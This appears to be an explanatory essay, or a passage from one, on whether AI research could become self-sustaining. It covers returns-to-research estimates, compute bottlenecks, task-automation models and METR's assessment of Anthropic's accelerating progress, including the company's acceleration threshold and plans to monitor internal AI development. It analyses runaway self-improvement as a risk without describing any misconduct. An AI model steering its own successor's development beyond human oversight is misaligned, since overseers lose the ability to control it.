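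Retraining the model could raise the limit. The clearest example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves, a search looked ahead and found better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those moves immediately. The next search started from better suggestions, so it could find stronger moves with the same computing power. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its improvement was fastest early on and then slowed sharply. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that people had designed the learning method and that it never changed.

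There is some evidence from language models too. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write study notes about a passage, train on them, and answer questions without seeing the passage again. Two rounds of training in how to write useful notes raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 47.0%, so the model had become better at producing its own training material. But it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones, and two rounds are too few to show whether such gains would continue.

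These results counter the claim that a self-improving system must stay within the limits of its original model. They don't show that retraining avoids diminishing returns, and retraining a large model makes each round much longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours on average, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while still working on a task (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026), whereas training a leading language model takes months. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the code that trains their own model, but they didn't attempt this because of the computing power required.

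## Estimates of whether AI software research can sustain itself

Nobody has run a loop in which AI systems do all the research needed to train their successors, so economists have used data on past progress to estimate whether such a loop would speed up. They mostly study a software-driven intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. AI companies have been buying chips and hiring people very quickly, so their fast progress doesn't show that AI could sustain it alone.

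### Why the threshold is 1

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI's growing contribution to research would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The answer depends on the returns to research, *r*, defined here as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

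Suppose AI systems do all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time. If *r* is above 1, the next doubling takes less than twice as much research, so it takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, it takes more than twice as much research and therefore more time.

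When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.7 times as much research as the one before. When *r* is 1.4, it takes about 1.6 times as much. In the table, the first doubling takes six months, and twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at the start | Research needed, *r* = 0.7 | Months, *r* = 0.7 | Research needed, *r* = 1.4 | Months, *r* = 1.4 |
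|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Second | 2 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Third | 4 | 7.2 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 8 | 19.5 | 14.6 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Fifth | 16 | 52.5 | 19.7 | 7.2 | 2.7 |

Software becomes 32 times as efficient in nearly five years with *r* at 0.7 and in 21 months with *r* at 1.4. In the slower case, progress never stops, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. In the faster case, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 33 months, which would require rounds of research that take almost no time.

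Ord also uses *r*, but for a different quantity, an exponent. The returns to research are above 1 whenever the exponent *p* in the growth equation is, and vice versa, but their values can differ a lot. In the chip example, the returns were 5 and *p* was 1.8.

### Measuring the returns

To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For example, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet halved every nine months. If research input in that field had doubled every twelve months, efficiency would have doubled one and a third times for each doubling of input, and *r* would be 1.33.

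Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
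| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most central values are above 1, and Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In their model, that is enough for an explosion. But three of the five ranges extend well below 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how fast progress would be if these estimates held. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an *r* of about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. They add that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits,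 but nobody knows how much progress is possible before that.

The data behind these estimates are weak. Compute and research effort grew together, so some gains attributed to research may have needed the extra compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs to see which innovations mattered. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If the stock of chips stopped growing, research might therefore yield much less than it did in the past.

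Most estimates also measure the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Research input is hard to measure too. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which gives the wrong answer if the number of contributors from neighbouring fields grew at a different rate.

Some of the errors could make *r* too low. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, including better tools. They may also undervalue capability, since many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested these equations on technologies growing by a few per cent a year, far less than the growth the equations are now being used to predict.

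### The compute bottleneck

Even a very high *r* may not speed up progress if AI researchers have to wait for chips, a possible limit called the compute bottleneck. Researchers have to train a model with a new method to find out whether the method is better, and a thousand times as many researchers can't run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips.

How much compute limits research depends on whether thought can replace experiments. Researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or learn as much from smaller ones. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. Labour and compute are substitutes when it is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Suppose the two inputs start out equally important, and labour then rises 100-fold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output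 almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Wages rose relative to the price of compute over this period, and they looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as a result. An elasticity of 2 means compute per employee rises by 2% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

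They ran the analysis in two ways. With research compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like strong substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest training runs, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

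The results differ because compute got cheaper while training runs got bigger. If the price of compute falls to a tenth and the largest training runs grow 100-fold, an experiment the size of the largest run costs ten times as much. The companies were spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the relevant input is compute, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as one would expect with substitutes. If it is large experiments, they kept paying for something that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

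If compute and labour are substitutes, an explosion again depends on whether *r* is above 1. If they are complements, the fixed stock of chips caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

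Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of possible large experiments constant from year to year, so the data contain no real variation in the input the second analysis is about. They admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

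Better algorithms won't necessarily remove the bottleneck. A method that halves the compute needed for experiments also halves the compute needed for the largest training runs, so an experiment of the same relative size still takes the same share of the chips. Learning more from small experiments would help. Researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. METR's investigation of Anthropic in late 2026 found no bottleneck, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

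### More kinds of research task, at a lower cost

In models based only on *r*, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of them that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough:

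- If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, but the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest.
- If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less AI labour.

The returns to each of the two have to be above 1. Efficiency returns are close to the *r* of earlier studies. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

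Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and calculates as follows:

1. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or 2.8 times a year. About 46% of that growth came from better software, so software alone accounts for roughly 1.3 doublings a year.
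2. Each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At 1.3 doublings a year, the human-only share of research halves about 1.7 times a year.
3. The human-only tasks put a ceiling on research output, however much AI labour is available. Halving their share raises this ceiling about sixfold, because the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks and because extra AI work partly makes up for scarce human work. The ceiling therefore doubles about 4.3 times a year.
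4. Dividing 4.3 by the 1.24 yearly doublings in staff gives capability returns of about 3.45.

Both estimates are above 1, but their 95% intervals extend below 1, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Only capability improved fast enough in 37% of the simulations, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%.

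Tadepalli says the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and at the central estimate, reducing them by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model.

The biggest uncertainty is how fast efficiency has been improving. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs would together remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

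Tadepalli's central rate combines four estimates that differ widely. The most heavily weighted is based on the falling price of using publicly available models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. It suggests that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, which on its own would give returns of 1.36. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scale-independent gains are only about 9% a year, which would give returns of about 0.1. If the stock of chips is fixed, it isn't obvious that the lower figure deserves less weight.

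The capability estimate also relies on little data. Tadepalli estimated how much work each doubling of the time horizon covers by fitting a curve to 15 tasks that had taken people between four and 18.5 hours. Including shorter tasks in the fit would lower capability returns to about 1.4, as would assuming that human and AI tasks can't substitute for each other at all. Either change alone leaves returns above 1, but both together would lower them to about 0.5.

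The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It omits the compute needed for their experiments and for training new models, so a shortage of either can't stop an explosion in the model. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, 49% is therefore much too high. On the other hand, the model treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task, such as choosing what to study, as merely more efficient. It also assumes that humans always keep some tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research.

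### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That would put its present strength at roughly 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is just enough for it to sustain itself. If this strength works like the *k* of Yudkowsky's reactor, then at 0.2 an improvement of 100 units would lead to another 20, then four, then less than one, for a total of 125. At 0.1, the total would be about 111. AI would still speed up research, but people and new chips would have to supply most of the progress.

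Naam, who calls the estimate tentative, also cites data from inside OpenAI. The number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) used per researcher grew 124-fold, but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Tokens doubled almost seven times while experiments rose by about two-thirds of a doubling, so each doubling in tokens brought only about a tenth of a doubling in experiments.

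The ratio is striking, but it covers only one step of the loop. Experiments need chips, so a compute shortage may have kept the number of experiments low even if the AI was doing useful work. The extra tokens may also have gone into choosing better experiments or checking them more carefully, which a count of experiments wouldn't measure.

OpenAI's records also suggest that research is harder for AI than benchmarks imply. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. From benchmark scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that rate on tasks of about four hours. He concedes that the benchmark and research tasks differ. If the gap is real, Tadepalli's estimate may have the wrong starting point, since it assumes that a longer time horizon on METR's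 tasks translates directly into more automated research. The estimate's growth rate could still be right if the time horizon on real research is lengthening just as fast.

Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't yet made research productive enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. They cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Naam stresses that Anthropic reported no tasks that AI had completed entirely by itself, which is consistent with those figures. If the share keeps rising at anything like that pace, a mid-2026 measurement of the loop's strength will soon be out of date.

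Naam doesn't think full automation would be enough for AI software research to sustain itself, because the returns would still diminish. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, he examines how much a larger AI workforce would speed up progress. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. But Naam finds that in actual tests, larger teams of agents solve many problems sooner, while the gains from adding agents shrink quickly on harder problems. If each doubling of the workforce adds only a fixed amount to the pace of progress, the loop can't sustain itself.

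Naam is right to question that λ, since economists usually assume that it can't exceed 1. But lowering λ to 1 while keeping *r* at about 1.4 only delays the tenfold speed-up from about 17 months to about 23. His argument works only if λ is far below 1, without a matching fall in β. The tests he relies on mostly measure how well teams solve set problems, so they may be a poor guide to how thousands of agents would perform on different parts of a research programme. Naam himself mentions that around 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

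Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistent AI systems suddenly found many results that people had missed. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research also counts against Naam's low figure. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a modest boost for human researchers to a runaway process. Staff at METR (2026) blame these conflicting definitions for much of the confusion.

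Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be next.

### How suddenly AI could take over the research

Forethought distinguishes two ways full automation would speed up progress. The pace would first rise because a company could assign a huge AI workforce to research. Whether the pace then kept rising would depend on *r*. The first rise could happen even if *r* were below 1, and it could come quickly because the chips would already be in place. Eth and Davidson think the first systems able to do all the research might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

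Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. These figures imply a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between two million and 200 million allowing for errors in either direction, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert AI researchers would need no more computing power than today's models, and that no chips would be used for customers or experiments.

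Partial automation would have a much smaller effect, but Tadepalli's equations show how quickly that could change. The table assumes an AI workforce equivalent to 1,000 times the human staff, but only on the tasks it can do. The middle column uses Tadepalli's central assumption about how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. The last column assumes that extra work can't make up for the shortfall at all.

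| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research output, central assumption | Research output, no substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2 |
| 90% | about 200 | 10 |
| 99% | about 960 | 100 |
| 100% | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

In the middle column, automating the first half of the tasks multiplies research output by about six, and automating the next 40% multiplies it by another 36. If the time horizon kept growing as it has since 2023, Tadepalli's estimates imply that the share of tasks automated would go from 50% to 90% in about eight months. Without any substitution, most of the increase would come even later, as AI took over the last 1% of the tasks. A company could therefore automate its research at a steady pace and see little effect for years before output rose sharply. These figures are for research output, and progress would rise by less if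 researchers duplicated one another's work or had to wait for chips to test their ideas.

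## Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025

Anthropic is probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and its use of its own AI is probably the main reason. Both conclusions come from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, the organisation behind the time horizon. METR studied a company that already has a large supply of AI labour, whereas the economists in the previous section had to guess how research would respond to one.

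### What METR saw and what it could publish

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

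Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's report. Mowshowitz notes that METR submitted about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust.

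### How much faster

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, so the earlier pace would have been about 15 points a year.

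Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how the index is built, because any such index must assume how far apart easy and hard tasks lie on its scale. Placing the hard tasks further apart makes recent gains look bigger. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

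The estimate also drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the unpublished evidence. Most of the team settled on a doubling, but some disagreed, and METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to a factor of 1.3 or 3. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. She adds that Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of research tasks appeared in the previous section, checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but came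 away convinced.

All these figures come from tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR says they could exaggerate progress on messier work, especially if Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. They could also understate it. For example, AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve some of the most famous problems in the field.

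### Why faster growth in compute does not explain it

Anthropic's training compute was growing both before and after October 2025. If compute grows by the same factor every year, it should add roughly the same number of points to the index every year, so it can cause an acceleration only if it starts growing faster.

If training compute had been growing fourfold a year and supplied half of the old progress, its contribution would have to triple for compute alone to double the overall pace. Compute would then have to grow 64-fold a year. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many parts of the process, so it would probably have noticed such growth. It says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

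A single model can still get an unusually large share of the compute. Rodriguez reports Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-time gain. Allowing for that gain reduces the estimated speed-up to about 1.4. Ord's objection to the benchmark estimate is fair, though the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on benchmarks.

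### What may have started the acceleration

METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. Rodriguez mentions hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possibilities. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a more specific cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later.

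Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) independently supports part of this. It tested whether straight or accelerating curves better predicted held-out data. Three of its four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

Rodriguez argues that causes such as hiring or a breakthrough can't explain why Anthropic's speed-up has lasted so long. But by nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's progress also kept its faster pace after 2024, before AI agents were good enough to do much of the research. A new training method can evidently speed up progress for a long time.

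The timing doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's acceleration began around when Claude became able to program on its own for hours, which fits the idea that Claude was speeding up the research. But better reasoning training could have both raised the benchmark scores and made Claude a better programmer.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It calls this estimate subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on a figure. METR also thinks the share has grown since late 2025, so something else could have started the acceleration before AI became the main cause.

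The 80% refers only to the extra progress. If the pace has doubled, AI supplies 0.8 of the additional 1, and without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The table repeats this calculation for both ends of METR's range. The calculation is simplified in that it treats the causes as separate amounts that add up.

| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI | Speed-up due to AI |
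|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

Even a modest overall speed-up requires AI to help researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the argument. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. She reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If methods supplied half of the old progress, they now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
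2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute hasn't sped up, effective labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of help needed keeps rising. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Cotra defines a tenfold increase as researchers doing everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to one another. That is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate their work. The estimate depends heavily on the second step. For example, if effective labour mattered twice as much as compute, methods could improve three times as fast with only about a fivefold increase in labour.

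### Staff who report being twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees put the effect even higher, reporting in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

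METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People voted by adding emoji reactions to a message, which takes little thought, and they were judging their own work rather than the company's progress. Someone who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the training run, and the result may be useless.

Earlier polls and surveys also show how quickly reported productivity gains can rise. A post by the forum user wunan quotes a median gain of twofold and a mean of over threefold from heavy users of AI at Anthropic in November 2025. By April 2026 the company was citing a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour. Redwood Research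 thought a gain that large was very unlikely at the time.

The reported gain rose sixfold, from two in November 2025 to 12 in October 2026. METR found that progress over roughly the same period was about twice as fast as before. By Cotra's reasoning, both results could be right, because doubling the rate of progress might take a tenfold gain in labour. But the surveys asked different groups of people, and the later one used a different model, so the match with Cotra's estimate could easily be a coincidence.

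In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's staff surveys for their small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It also pointed to its own research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

A controlled experiment would be better, but such experiments have become hard to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at METR. In the first, in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI. The second began in August 2025 with newer tools, but many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small. The researchers also couldn't reliably time people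 who had several agents working at once. Neither experiment therefore gives a usable estimate of the speedup from the models Anthropic now has.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's code records measure output without relying on people's estimates of their own productivity. According to Anthropic, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person was steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code added, and that its success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

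These figures show that Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, but they don't measure how much research gets done. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The 80% share also doesn't measure who decided what the code should do. Code that Claude wrote counts toward it whether an engineer gave detailed instructions or left the whole problem to Claude.

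Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thinks the figure is still informative. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is as valuable as before and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time on code and half on everything else, and always needs the two in the same proportion. If writing code took no time, she could spend all her time on everything else, which would double both her total output and the amount of code she needed. An eightfold rise in code therefore can't all be useful if that proportion stays fixed. Either the extra code partly replaces her other work, in which case her research may have sped up a lot, or much of the extra code is of little use.

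A comment on Kwa's post describes how the second possibility could arise. When code is easier to produce, people can test more ideas for new products, but they may not find good ideas any more often. Each test would still take less effort, but the benefit would be much smaller than the amount of code suggests.

### Whether each round made the next one cheaper

There is good evidence that AI has reduced the human labour needed for each trial at Anthropic. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. Another described giving Claude ten ideas at once and keeping whichever worked. The company's estimate that AI did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision by August (see the previous section) also supports this.

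Even so, an improvement can take as much labour as before, or more, if finding it requires enough extra trials. Those trials and the agents that run them also use chips. METR saw Anthropic's spending on agents and its estimates of algorithmic progress, which could help show how much labour and compute each improvement now takes, but the public has no such figures.

The shape of the curve doesn't show a self-reinforcing loop either. METR's main result is a change from one slope to a steeper one. In the growth equation, that could be a one-time rise in the pace *k*, like the one more efficient architecture search could have brought. If each improvement sped up the search for the next one enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding it, the line would keep getting steeper. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen again and says it may have given them too little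 weight. But it is hard to tell a curve from a straight line with only a year of data from a handful of models.

Cotra's third step offers some indirect evidence for the loop. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company that stays at twice its old pace needs its research effort to grow faster than before. Cotra assumes that Anthropic's hiring hasn't sped up enough to provide that growth, and concludes that its AI must be helping more with each new model. The argument is good if AI caused most of the speed-up and ideas at Anthropic are getting harder to find at the usual rate. But if a late switch to reasoning training made new easy improvements available, the company could have kept the faster pace for a while without much more help from AI.

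The length of a round is also unclear. The three unreleased models finished training between July and October, which might suggest that Anthropic produces a new generation every month or two. But dprkay notes that two of the internal models on METR's chart share dates with public ones and suspects they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, the interval between them is not a full round.

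People still direct most of the work. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Some researchers described early signs that this could change soon. The acceleration METR found therefore involved heavy AI assistance, but AI does not yet design its successor by itself.

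### No clear bottleneck, with little confidence

METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments and data. But its view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, and METR says it isn't confident in this finding.

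The assessment is evidence against the most pessimistic view of the compute bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implied that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments. If AI labour has made Anthropic's methods improve even twice as fast while compute grew at its usual rate, that estimate can't be right for Anthropic. But this evidence depends on METR being right to attribute the speed-up to AI. Anthropic's stock of chips also kept growing, whereas a software-driven intelligence explosion would have to continue without that growth.

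METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because, given diminishing returns and the need for more compute, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. Now that it has seen no strong sign of diminishing returns at Anthropic, it warns of a significant risk that progress will speed up further. Cotra says that naively extrapolating a compounding speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year, but it is unclear from the public evidence whether the speed-up compounds.

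### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had set a threshold for acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it uses to manage dangerous capabilities. As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely.

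In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, though Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. The private version of the report put the speedup closer to the twofold threshold. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

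Anthropic has since changed its position. In early November, it said in its stock market listing documents that it might imminently meet the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, citing the current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish had also promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed of progress. That report could help answer the question of cost if it shows how much labour and compute successive improvements took.

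### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. So a high share of AI-written code doesn't guarantee faster progress.

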